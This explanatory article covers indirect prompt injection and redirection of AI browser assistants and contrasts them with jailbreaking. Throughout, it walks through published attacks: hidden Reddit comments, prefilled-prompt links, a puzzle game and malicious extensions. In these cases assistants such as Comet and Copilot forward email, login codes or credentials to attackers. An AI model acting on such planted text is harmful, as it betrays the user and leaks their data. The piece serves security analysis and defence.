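# How crafted wording redirects AI browser assistants, and how this differs from jailbreaking a chatbot

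## How a browser assistant turns words into actions

A browser assistant is an AI model that reads and operates web pages to carry out requests made in ordinary language. An ordinary browser responds to addresses, clicks and keystrokes, each with a fixed effect. With an assistant, the user can type "find a cheaper flight on the same day", and the model works out which addresses, clicks and keystrokes are needed. Researchers also call such a system a browser agent or web agent, and they call a browser with a built-in assistant an agentic browser.

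Because a browser assistant takes instructions in ordinary language, anyone who can get words in front of its model has some chance of steering it. Redirection is a change in the assistant's actions, caused by crafted wording, away from what its user asked for or its developer allows. A jailbreak, the older problem, is wording that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. How far the two are the same problem, as people often assume, depends a good deal on how they work, above all on who wrote the words and what the model could do after reading them.

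### The products in late 2026

Four recent products recur in the research. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written by the founder of a company that runs such an agent, dates Perplexity's Comet to July 2025 and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas to October 2025. OpenAI has since retired Atlas. Its notice to users, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, gave 9 August 2026 as the browser's last day and directed them to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Google Chrome extension. Findings about Atlas therefore describe a discontinued browser, and new tests are needed to show whether its successors share its weaknesses.

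Comet is still on the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of deployed agents, rated it the most autonomous system it covered because Comet doesn't stop for approval once a task has begun. Perplexity has since started requiring paid credits for browser control, Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*. The company also faces a class action over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works, according to Chen (2026) in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*.

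Gemini in Chrome, Google's browser assistant, answers questions about the open page and carries out multi-step tasks through a feature called auto browse. It reached Android phones in the United States in August 2026, with auto browse available on the two more expensive subscription plans (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). In early December, Google extended auto browse to its cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*).

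Claude in Chrome, an extension from Anthropic, began as a pilot in 2025. It now comes with every paid Claude plan and can act without asking the user to approve each step, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. It works in the user's own browser, with their existing logins. *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* (2026) describes Anthropic's other option, a separate browser in the desktop app that shares nothing with the user's own unless the user chooses. OpenAI makes a similar division and recommends its Chrome extension for tasks that need a signed-in session or tabs already open, 9to5Mac reports. The choice affects security as much as convenience, because an assistant in a signed-in browser can do most of what the user's accounts allow.

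### One round of the loop

The model in a browser assistant takes in text, and often images, and writes text. It controls the browser only through a surrounding program, the harness, which gathers the model's input and carries out the actions specified in its output.

A round starts when the harness assembles one long text. The developer's standing instructions usually come first, with a list of the available actions (click, type, scroll, go to an address). The user's request follows. Next is a running record of the user's instructions and the assistant's observations and responses at each step, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the interaction history in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. The harness adds the current page as the newest observation. Products differ in the details, and some compress the history to save space, but the model usually receives all of it as a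 single sequence.

The model then writes a short text naming an action and a target. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as observing the page, reasoning about progress on the task, and issuing an action. The harness performs the action, captures the changed page and adds it to the record, so the next round begins with a somewhat longer text. The loop ends when the model writes an answer for the user instead of an action, or when it hands control back.

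Developers can add a check between the model choosing an action and the browser carrying it out. OpenAI explains in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it designed the Atlas agent to ask for confirmation before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Chrome uses a second model to approve or reject each proposed action. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that this second model receives a description of the action but none of the unfiltered page, so the page's wording cannot influence it directly.

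### What the model gets to see of a page

The harness can pass a page to the model as code. This is the most direct method, but it often works poorly because modern pages bury their content in markup. Vardanyan describes a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)", a plain number box, that takes more than 100 lines of code.

A more compact source is the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers already maintain for screen readers. It lists headings, buttons and text boxes with their labels and leaves out decoration. Vardanyan's weight field becomes only two entries in the tree, a heading numbered 38 and a text box numbered 39. To fill in the box, the model writes a command to type text into element 39, and the harness finds that element and types the text. The method depends on how carefully the site's makers labelled its elements. Many sites have unlabelled buttons, and web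 applications that draw their contents on a blank canvas, such as Google Sheets and Figma, expose few individual elements.

The third option is to give the model a screenshot, on which it picks a point to click. A screenshot preserves layout, so the model sees roughly what the user sees, but it has trouble with small targets. When Vardanyan tested Atlas in October 2025, it behaved as if it worked from screenshots and sometimes spent several minutes failing to choose a day in a small pop-up calendar. Vardanyan's own agent combines screenshots with the accessibility tree.

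These formats all leave out who wrote each part of the page, and that omission matters most for redirection. Web pages rarely come from a single party. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that found third-party content on 92% of pages, with 66 third parties on the median site among the top thousand. The browser tracks to some extent where content comes from and limits what each element can do. Once the harness has flattened the page into text or an image, an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button differ only in their wording. The harness could not simply copy the missing information from the browser. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that the browser's standard origin tracking attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself, because it treats whatever an outside script writes into a page as the site's own. Some third-party content may also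 reach the model while being invisible to the user.

### Roles, rules and attacks

Models do get one kind of information about sources, called a role, which is a label that marks a stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. Anthropic explains that when Claude requests a web page or an email, the contents come back as the result of a tool call, under the tool's label. That label applies to the whole result, so it identifies the text as something a tool fetched but doesn't identify who wrote each sentence.

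The instruction hierarchy assigns authority to these labels. Developer text outranks user text, and user text outranks text that tools and pages return. If a user asks for a summary in French and the article contains the words "reply in German", the summary should be in French. Parker writes that Chrome directs Gemini to strongly prefer user and system instructions over page content. This preference is learned and can fail. Parker calls the planning model "inherently vulnerable" as long as it reads untrusted pages. Researchers can study why models mix up their sources by taking measurements inside the models.

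Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. It concerns the content of a request, unlike the instruction hierarchy, which concerns who is making it. A jailbreak defeats refusal training, and the user usually writes it.

Prompt injection is untrusted text that a model treats as an instruction with more authority than its source has. In direct injection, the person addressing the model writes the text, typically to make the model set aside the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the text is in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and the user may never see it. Researchers disagree about where direct injection stops and jailbreaking starts. Indirect injection is easier to distinguish from jailbreaking because its author is neither the user nor the developer, and the action it requests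 need not be harmful in itself. Refusal training does little to stop an injected request to forward an email, for example, because forwarding an email is fine when the user wants it.

Experiments usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's aim is met. Its meaning depends on what counts as an attempt and as a success, so rates from tests that define these differently can't show which assistant is safer. Anthropic's current test gave rates of 17.6% for its model Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% for the later Opus 5, both without added safeguards. Those rates cover only attacks that reached the model, leaving out runs in which the assistant never came across the planted text. Iqbal counts an attack as getting past his system's planner even when the most it could produce is a question to the user.

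The same-origin policy is a browser rule that stops a script on a page from one origin from directly reading data that belongs to a page from another. An origin, as Wang and colleagues define it, consists of a page's scheme (http or https), host name and port number, and the browser denies access if any of the three differs. The policy does not stop a user from copying a bank balance from one tab and pasting it into another. An assistant is software, but it reads and types where a person would, and what it read on one site stays in its interaction history when it moves to the next. It can therefore carry data between sites without any script breaking the rule.

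### Three ways in

Crafted wording can enter this loop through the user's own request. Here the browser assistant is most like a chatbot, because the user deliberately writes the words to make the model do something its developer has ruled out. However, the browser assistant may respond with a series of actions on live websites instead of a written answer.

Users can also submit wording that someone else wrote, by pasting an address copied from a message or clicking a link that fills in the assistant's prompt. The start screen pictured in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* has the address of a holiday-rental site typed into a search bar, on the same screen where people put questions to ChatGPT. Product design makes the problem more likely when one box accepts both addresses and requests, because the software has to decide which of the two a pasted string is. If it treats the string as a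 request, the model receives a stranger's words labelled as the user's. The *AI Agent Index* records that security researchers found attacks on Comet in 2025 that used web addresses to extract data from services the user had connected.

The remaining route is text on a page, which is where indirect prompt injection happens. The attacker does not have to own the page. Parker lists user reviews and third-party frames among the places where such text can appear, and OpenAI adds email attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts. The user may only have asked for help with a page that contains a stranger's text.

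### An example: the unread mail

Suppose a user types "Summarise my unread mail" while a news site is open. In the first round the model reads the developer's instructions, the request and the news page, and calls for the address of the mail service. In the second round it reads the inbox, finds four unread messages and calls for a click on the first. The third round brings the text of that message. The model works through the others in the same way and then writes its summary, which ends the loop. By the time it has opened a message, the text in front of it has these parts:

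| Part of the text | Who wrote it | Role label |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and the list of actions | The assistant's developer | Developer |
| "Summarise my unread mail" | The user | User |
| Earlier actions, such as opening the inbox | The model | Model |
| Menus and buttons of the mail page | The mail service | Tool |
| Senders' names, subject lines and messages | Whoever sent each message | Tool |

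If one of the four messages comes from a stranger and contains a sentence meant for the assistant, that sentence sits in the last row, with the same label as the mail service's buttons and a note from the user's sister. The harness cannot simply leave it out, because the task is to read the messages. Under the instruction hierarchy, the model should treat the sentence as content rather than an instruction. It may report that the message contains an odd request, and should then go on to the next message.

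If the model treats the sentence as an instruction, its next action changes. In OpenAI's hypothetical version of this case, the assistant is summarising the inbox when it forwards sensitive tax documents to the attacker. The harness would carry out that step like any other unless a check stopped it, and the step would look to the mail service like a signed-in user forwarding a message. The sentence also stays in the interaction history, so it can influence a choice several rounds later, when the assistant is on a different message or site.

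The breadth of the request matters too. If the user asks only for a summary, forwarding a document is clearly outside the task, which gives both the model and any later check a reason to reject it. OpenAI advises against telling the assistant to go through the mail and "take whatever action is needed", because a stranger's request for a document can then look like part of the task.

The user in this example wrote four harmless words, whereas in a typical jailbreak the user's own message is the attack. If the stranger's sentence had arrived through a link that filled in the prompt, it would be in the second row of the table, under the user's label, and a model that correctly followed the instruction hierarchy would give it the same authority as the user's own words.

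## What researchers have shown on real products

Researchers have gotten strangers' text labeled as the user's in several commercial assistants, and they have redirected more assistants with text on a web page. Most public knowledge of these weaknesses comes from such demonstrations. A researcher prepares a link or page that contains instructions, records what the assistant does, reports the result to the vendor and then publishes it, usually after giving the vendor time to fix the problem.

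A demonstration proves that an attack can work, but not how often, because the researcher needs only one success and has little reason to publish failed attempts. This matters less when the fault is in ordinary program code. Code that sends a string of text to the wrong place generally does so every time, so one recording is enough to show how that version of the product behaves. A model's response to the same wording can change from run to run, so one recording can't show whether the assistant complies nine times in ten or once in fifty.

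### The Atlas address bar

On 24 October 2025, a few days after OpenAI released Atlas, NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI systems, published a weakness in the browser's address bar. The bar accepted both web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) described a string that looked like a web address at a glance but was not a valid one. When Atlas could not read the string as an address, it passed the whole string to the model as a request, including the instructions inside. Other browsers commonly run a web search when someone types plain text into this bar, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say*, whereas Atlas sent the text to an assistant that could take actions.

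For the attack to work, the user had to put the string into the address bar, normally by copying and pasting it in the belief that it was a link. Jordà suggested that an attacker could place the string behind a "copy link" button so that the user would not see its odd ending before pasting. In the demonstration, Atlas opened a new tab and loaded NeuralTrust's own website.

Jordà also described two more serious outcomes, a fake Google page that collects passwords and an instruction to delete the user's spreadsheets from Google Drive, but published no test of either. Atlas would probably open the fake page, since it had already opened another site on command. Deleting files would take several actions inside a signed-in account, where Atlas had some protection. SC Media noted that the agent paused on sensitive sites, such as those of banks, to make sure the user was watching, and that users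 could choose to run it logged out. The test that opened a company's home page doesn't show whether those measures would have prevented the deletion.

NeuralTrust found, confirmed and published the weakness on the same day, which left OpenAI no time to fix it first. Jordà's timeline lists no reply from OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI discussed prompt injection in general in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), saying that, like scams and social engineering, it "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company planned to keep attacking its own product with automated tools and to quickly fix any weaknesses the tools found.

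That answer is too pessimistic for the address bar. Jordà's remedies included parsing addresses more strictly and giving users a visible choice between visiting a site and asking the assistant, and neither relies on the model to resist anything. The model had followed the instruction hierarchy correctly, but the browser had wrongly labeled the string as a trusted user instruction. Jordà called such strings jailbreaks, but developers don't train models to refuse to open public websites.

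### Links that fill in the prompt

Clicking a link takes less effort from a victim than copying and pasting. Many AI services let a link include a prompt in its address. The page opens with the prompt already filled in, and some services submit it immediately. Vendors offer this as a convenience, but it also lets whoever writes the link write the user's message.

Tenable, a security company, reported this problem in ChatGPT to OpenAI on 15 April 2025. According to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, OpenAI had a fix running for every user by 30 April. Part of the fix limited automatic submission, using a signal that browsers send about whether a request came from another site, so here too the model did not have to recognise a trick.

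The same pattern turned up in Comet a few months later. LayerX, which sells browser security to businesses, reported it to Perplexity on 27 August 2025 and named it CometJacking. The Hacker News (2025) covered it in October. When the user clicked a link, Comet treated part of the address as an instruction to look in its memory of the user and in connected services such as Gmail. In one of LayerX's tests the assistant copied messages from a connected email account to LayerX's server, and in another it copied calendar invitations. Perplexity had a check to stop private data from leaving, but it did not recognise the data once the assistant had encoded it.

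Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That is hard to reconcile with a link that sends a user's email to a stranger. But LayerX also claimed more than it tested. The tests it describes covered email and calendars, yet in its summary it wrote of stealing any sensitive data exposed in the browser. Later in the post, it raised the possibility of sending mail in the user's name and searching company drives.

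The third case, Reprompt, targeted Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Varonis, a data-security company, published it in January 2026. The victim clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a prefilled prompt. Copilot then ran the prompt in the victim's signed-in session and sent personal information to the researchers' server. The exchange continued even after the victim closed the chat. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) lists the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history among the data taken. Copilot Personal answers questions and can fetch web addresses, but in this attack it did not click through sites as Comet does, so Reprompt is better evidence about prefilled links than about browser assistants.

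Most of the attacker's instructions were not in the link. According to Varonis' *Reprompt*, they came in the server's replies, and Copilot sent a little more data each time it followed them. The attack was part prefilled prompt, because it began with text labeled as the user's, and part indirect injection, because it continued with text the assistant had fetched. Someone who inspected only the link could not have worked out what data Copilot would send.

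Reprompt relied partly on persuasion, unlike the Atlas case. Varonis found that Copilot would not usually fetch an address just because a prompt told it to, so the researchers gave it a false but harmless-looking reason. To protect sensitive data, Copilot also altered it in outgoing requests, but only in the first request. Better training might help a model recognize a false reason, but closing the gap in the data check required a change to the product.

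Microsoft had patched the fault by the time Varonis published its findings, and business customers on Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected. In June 2026, however, Varonis added a note about SearchLeak, a similar attack chain in Copilot Enterprise Search, a business product. SearchLeak also started from a prefilled prompt, and the assistant in Enterprise Search has the same access to company files as the employee using it.

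Varonis cites both Tenable's work on ChatGPT and LayerX's on Comet, so these discoveries were not independent. But the same convenience feature failed in products that three companies had built separately, which is better evidence of a general design problem than any one recording. The vendors' responses differed far more than the faults did. OpenAI took about two weeks to fix its version, Microsoft patched one product and then had trouble in another, and Perplexity saw no security problem.

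### Brave's report on Comet

An attacker who can get the assistant to follow instructions on a web page doesn't need a special link. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the browser company Brave, showed this on Comet in August 2025. Their *Agentic Browser Security* describes a user who opens a Reddit post and clicks Comet's button to summarise the page. One of the comments contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader chooses to see it.

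When the user asked for a summary, Comet read the comment with the rest of the page and acted on it without further input from the user. It went to the user's Perplexity account page, found the user's email address, and had Perplexity send a one-time login code to that address. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code. Then it posted the address and the code on Reddit as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

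The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on Reddit from reading the user's inbox, but it did not stop Comet, which was working in the user's signed-in browser. Anyone who could comment on Reddit could have tried this attack.

Chaikin and Sahib attribute the fault to Comet passing page text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. If they are right, the model lacked even the coarse label that marks a whole page as a tool's output. But they inferred this from the behaviour of another company's product, and a model that did get the label might have done the same thing.

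Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days, on 27 July 2025, and put in a first fix, which Brave found incomplete when it retested a day later. The vulnerability appeared to be fixed by 13 August, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave later added an update saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. If a vendor blocks only the page or phrasing in a report, the model may still follow instructions phrased differently, even though the original demonstration no longer works.

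Brave reported another attack on Comet in October. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported that instructions in a screenshot could reach the model even when a person could not see them. Brave also redirected Fellou, another AI browser, using the content of a site the assistant visited. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that Brave's post did not make clear whether either vendor had fixed its bug, and said he was "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole".

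Brave recommended keeping the user's instructions separate from the page's content, checking each proposed action against the user's request, asking the user before anything sensitive, and separating the assistant's browsing from ordinary browsing. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib says OpenAI adopted several of these recommendations in Atlas. This is Brave's account of its own influence, though Atlas was certainly designed to ask for confirmation before sensitive steps.

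Other firms got similar results on other products, so the problem Brave found is probably not limited to one careless product. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several agentic browsers that ranged from spreading false information to leaking data between sites. The firm compared them to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs inside a page the user trusts, and cross-site request forgery, in which one site makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is signed in. Browser makers and site owners spent years building defences against both of these older attacks.

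In August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, Zenity Labs presented attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, the researchers used ordinary material such as an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, and the victims did not have to click on anything. Michael Bargury, Zenity's technology chief, told Forkast that agentic browsers are "trading away decades of hard-won security engineering for convenience". A year after Brave's first report, researchers could still redirect the best-known products with text from a stranger, though it is unknown how often their attempts failed.

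### BioShocking

The user in Brave's demonstration asked for a summary, which doesn't require opening Gmail. In BioShocking, which LayerX made public in June 2026, the user asked the assistant to play a game. The name comes from the video game BioShock, whose main character has been conditioned to accept a false reality and obey orders.

LayerX built a web page with a puzzle and asked six products to solve it: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude's Chrome extension. In the published walkthrough, the puzzle starts with simple arithmetic. The page rejects the assistant's correct answer because the game rewards wrong ones. Once the assistant works this out, it gives a wrong answer and moves on.

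Next, the game sends the assistant to another address to copy the contents of a text box. The address redirects to a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. In the scenario, the repository belongs to the user's employer, and the user's signed-in browser can open it. A file there contains a username and password for another computer. The assistant copies them, answers the last question and wins the game, and the attacker then has the username and password. LayerX reports that all six products completed this final step and that none treated it as a breach of its safety rules. It describes the assistant as "actively celebrating" the result.

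The credentials were test data in a plain text file in a repository that LayerX controlled, so no company lost a password. LayerX also did not demonstrate everything it promised in its introduction, which includes changing passwords and installing malware. Some coverage overstated the result further. Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) gave saved passwords, session cookies and private tokens as examples of what the game's hidden code really was, but the published walkthrough has only one file of login details.

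According to LayerX, an assistant that treats its situation as a game follows the game's rules instead of its safety rules, and the wrong sums are what lead it to stop treating the situation as real. This may be right, but the test can't establish it, because LayerX reports no comparison with a page that made the same request without a game, or with a game that rewarded correct answers. The wrong sums might have contributed a great deal to the result or nothing at all.

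A more ordinary explanation is that a game has to tell its player what to do, so a user who asks an assistant to win one has more or less invited it to follow the page's instructions. The instruction hierarchy then helps less than it does when the user asks for a summary, because obeying the page is part of the request. The redirect also looked like the next stage of the puzzle, so the assistant may have taken the file for part of the game without ever concluding that safety rules no longer applied. A sensible assistant should still have stopped when it reached a company's code repository, but on this reading it failed to notice where it was.

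The two explanations suggest different fixes. LayerX recommends that assistants raise an alarm when they read on a page that normal rules don't apply, which would help if the attack works because of the false reality. It also recommends that assistants ask the user before reading anything in a signed-in account, and that users be able to limit in advance what a session can access. Asking the user whether to copy data from the employer's repository, for example, would interrupt the attack under either explanation.

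LayerX told the vendors long before it told the public. Its own record of their responses is as follows.

| Vendor | Product | Date of report | Status according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark | Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
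| Sigmabrowser | Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Anthropic | Claude's Chrome extension | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

"Patch failed" means that Anthropic changed something but did not fully stop the demonstration, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers*. Perplexity closed the report without fixing the issue. These accounts of the vendors' responses come from LayerX's description of its own correspondence. Android Authority repeated them as LayerX's claims and quoted no vendor, and SecurityWeek also reported that OpenAI had patched the issue. Neither outlet explains what OpenAI changed, so "fixed" could mean anything from blocking one test page to a lasting change in how Atlas handled signed-in accounts. OpenAI retired Atlas less than two months later.

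LayerX's attacks must have first succeeded before it reported them to the vendors, which for five of the six products means October 2025 or earlier. Vendors often update the models behind these products. LayerX evidently retested Claude's extension after Anthropic's patch, but its table doesn't show whether the products of the vendors that never answered still behaved the same way in June 2026. LayerX also doesn't say how many attempts it made on each product. Success on all six is a weaker result if some products needed twenty tries than if each complied on the first.

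LayerX describes BioShocking in jailbreaking terms throughout, such as guardrails that break, although the crafted wording came from a web page and the user had asked only for a game. Whether the attack counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition. The story told to the model seems to matter more in BioShocking than in the other demonstrations on real products.

### BragJack, where the attacker needs no story

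A malicious browser extension can give an assistant commands without persuading it. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, a browser and AI agent security company, demonstrated this under the name BragJack on five products: Gemini Live in Chrome, Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The Hacker News reported it on 16 September 2026 in *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*.

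In each product, the model runs on the vendor's servers, while a component in the browser can do things such as view the screen or carry out actions. This component accepts commands from one trusted web page belonging to the vendor. Weizman's extension tampered with that page and sent commands through it, so they appeared to come from the vendor. It needed two common extension permissions, one of which ad blockers also use.

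The attack required the victim to have the extension installed and running, a substantial condition that Brave's and LayerX's attacks did not have. After that, the victim had to do little or nothing. The Hacker News mentions a single click in its text and none in its table of results.

The extension could direct the AI agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In Chrome itself, it could not direct the agent, but it could read files on the user's computer and switch on the camera and microphone. In Comet, it could also access local files and browsing history, and the researchers considered Comet the worst case because Perplexity had given its agent such broad powers. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, describes the extension making an agent summarise the user's emails and send the summary out.

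Trent reports that the technique is called "Prompt Forcing", as distinct from prompt injection, which is a useful distinction. In Brave's case, the model had text from two sources and treated the wrong one as authoritative. Under BragJack, the extension supplied all of the agent's instructions through the channel reserved for real ones, so even a model with perfect judgement about web pages would have had no reason to suspect them. In Chrome, the extension took over the camera and files and left the agent alone, so the model's judgement played no part. Only the makers of the browser and the assistant can fix this kind of vulnerability, by stopping extensions from reaching the trusted page.

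The Chrome and Edge faults are both in the CVE list, the standard public register of software vulnerabilities. Google fixed the Chrome fault in January 2026, before Weizman first described it in March, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated its severity 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the Edge fault, rated 4.2, on 2 July. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome have no CVE entries, and Forever Security is the only source for them, as The Hacker News points out. Forever Security does list a bounty, the reward a vendor pays for a reported fault, of $7,000 for Comet, $900 for Opera Neon and $600 for Claude in Chrome, and if those figures are right, each vendor thought the report was worth paying for.

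Extensions can also deceive the user instead of the assistant. In October 2025, SquareX Labs showed that a malicious extension could imitate Comet's assistant panel, and later Atlas's, according to SC Media. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, published in November 2026, describes an extension that could reach beyond the browser, using a feature called Dispatch to run code on the user's computer through Claude Desktop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share its design.

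### Who reports these faults

Nearly everyone who published these demonstrations benefits when people worry about browser assistants. LayerX sells protection for Comet, one of the browsers it attacks, according to TechIntelPro. NeuralTrust and Forever Security offer product demos on their websites, and Varonis ends its account of Reprompt by inviting readers to try its software. Brave, which sells no protection for Comet, was developing a rival agent, Leo, when it examined Comet, as Chaikin and Sahib mention at the start of their post.

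Security companies' commercial interest is more likely to affect which results they publish and how they describe them than to lead them to fake recordings. They depend on their reputations, other researchers can repeat a published attack, and vendors have a strong incentive to expose a fake. Google's and Microsoft's repairs confirm that at least those faults existed. But a report that an assistant ignored a malicious comment would attract few customers, so failed attacks tend to go unpublished. Companies also tend to describe more than they tested. NeuralTrust, for example, got an assistant to open a tab, then described how an attack could delete spreadsheets. It helps to distinguish what an assistant did in a test from what the company thinks it could do.

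A vendor's silence or denial is weak evidence that its product is safe, because vendors have their own interests. Perplexity dismissed CometJacking as having no security impact, yet a month earlier it had accepted Brave's report on the same browser and tried to fix the flaw. Outsiders usually see only the finder's account of these exchanges.

Published demonstrations are a poor basis for ranking products. Perplexity's Comet appears in CometJacking, both of Brave's reports, BioShocking, Zenity's presentation and BragJack, but it also came out three months before Atlas, acts with less supervision than its competitors and was an obvious target for anyone making a point about AI browsers. To find out whether Comet's assistant is easier to redirect than the others, researchers would have to run the same attacks on all of them many times and count failed attempts as well as successes. The record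 does support criticism of how Perplexity handled some of the reports.

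## How redirection and jailbreaking are defined and told apart

Jordà used the term "jailbreaks" for the strings that exploited the Atlas address bar, and LayerX described BioShocking in jailbreaking terms, although neither attack began with a user asking for something harmful. Other researchers would probably classify both as prompt injection. The name matters in practice because it influences which fix developers try. A developer who mistakes the address-bar fault for a jailbreak will try to improve refusal training, which doesn't cover opening a website.

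### Willison's distinction, and Schulhoff's change of mind

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, and by March 2024 he was complaining that he kept seeing it applied to jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). His definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, separate the two by what the attacker targets. Prompt injection is an attack on an application built on a language model, made by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt that the application's developer wrote. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters in the model itself. Under Willison's definition, an attack that doesn't join trusted and untrusted text is not prompt injection.

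A translation service might add whatever a visitor types to the developer's instruction to translate it into French. A visitor who types an instruction to write a limerick, and gets one, has carried out a prompt injection, even though the result is harmless. Persuading a model with no application around it to give advice on weapons is jailbreaking but not prompt injection, because there is no trusted text for the request to override.

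A browser assistant always meets Willison's condition that untrusted text is joined to trusted text, because the harness combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page in every round. The condition is therefore met even when a user types in a jailbreak. Classifying the attack depends on which protection failed, and the input alone may not show that. In Willison's wording, the user is also the untrusted party, which suits a public web form, but the user of a browser assistant is more often the person who needs protecting.

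Sander Schulhoff, who runs the training site Learn Prompting, used to see jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. He defined injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking as tricking a chatbot into breaking its company's terms of service. He had found no agreed definitions when he wrote a paper on the subject, so he relied on what he took to be the community's consensus. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (February 2024), he reported that a conversation on X had changed his mind. Riley Goodside, who first publicised prompt injection, had posted an attack that used invisible text. Another participant questioned whether it was prompt injection, and Willison replied with his distinction.

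A later version of the article, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), defines injection as overriding the developer's instructions and jailbreaking as bypassing the model's safety mechanisms. It adds that jailbreak prompts don't involve any developer instructions. That claim is too strong, because commercial chatbots normally run with instructions from their developer. Read literally, it would exclude almost all jailbreaks of ChatGPT, the article's own example. Willison's definition avoids this problem because it allows developer instructions to be present in a jailbreak, as long as they aren't the target.

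### OWASP and NIST

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, classed jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list. According to Real Python, the entry defines a jailbreak as an injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. But OWASP recommended different remedies for the two. According to a Japanese translation of the entry, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, developers can reduce injection with safeguards in the system prompt and in how they handle input, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

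OWASP (2026) issued a new edition of its checklist in August. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, summarises OWASP's definition of prompt injection as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. That would include any successful jailbreak, and might include a muddled sentence typed in good faith. This breadth suits a checklist, since a company first needs to know that outsiders can steer its model. It is less helpful for a browser assistant, where the user and the author of a page may want opposite things, because a definition based on the developer's intentions doesn't identify which of them the assistant failed.

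NIST, the US standards agency, has moved closer to Willison's view. In January 2024, Willison objected in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the agency's taxonomy of attacks had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The next year's edition (NIST, 2025) puts both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under a wider heading, "direct prompting attack", for attacks by a system's main user. In direct prompt injection, the user's instructions come after higher-trust ones, such as the developer's. Indirect injection has its own heading because a third party carries it out by controlling something the model will read. NIST notes that the person harmed by indirect injection is in many cases the main user.

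NIST also classifies attacks by their aims. A jailbreak serves "misuse enablement", which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how people may use a system. Indirect injection can make a system unavailable, make it produce what the attacker wants, or expose private information. For example, a browser assistant might stop working, misreport a page or leak email. Each of these harms the user, whereas a jailbreak gives the user what they wanted.

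However, NIST defines a jailbreak in its taxonomy as an attack by the main user, then lists jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection, where the attacker is someone else. These uses conflict unless the word has two meanings. It seems to refer both to a kind of attack, defined by who is attacking and why, and to a style of persuasion, such as role-play, that anyone can use. Some of the dispute over terms comes from writers using one meaning while their readers assume the other.

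### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programs use SQL to give databases commands. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database may run it. NIST sees a similar flaw in language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel.

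Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The developer fixes the command in advance and sends the visitor's text separately, as a value, so the database never runs that text as a command, whatever it contains.

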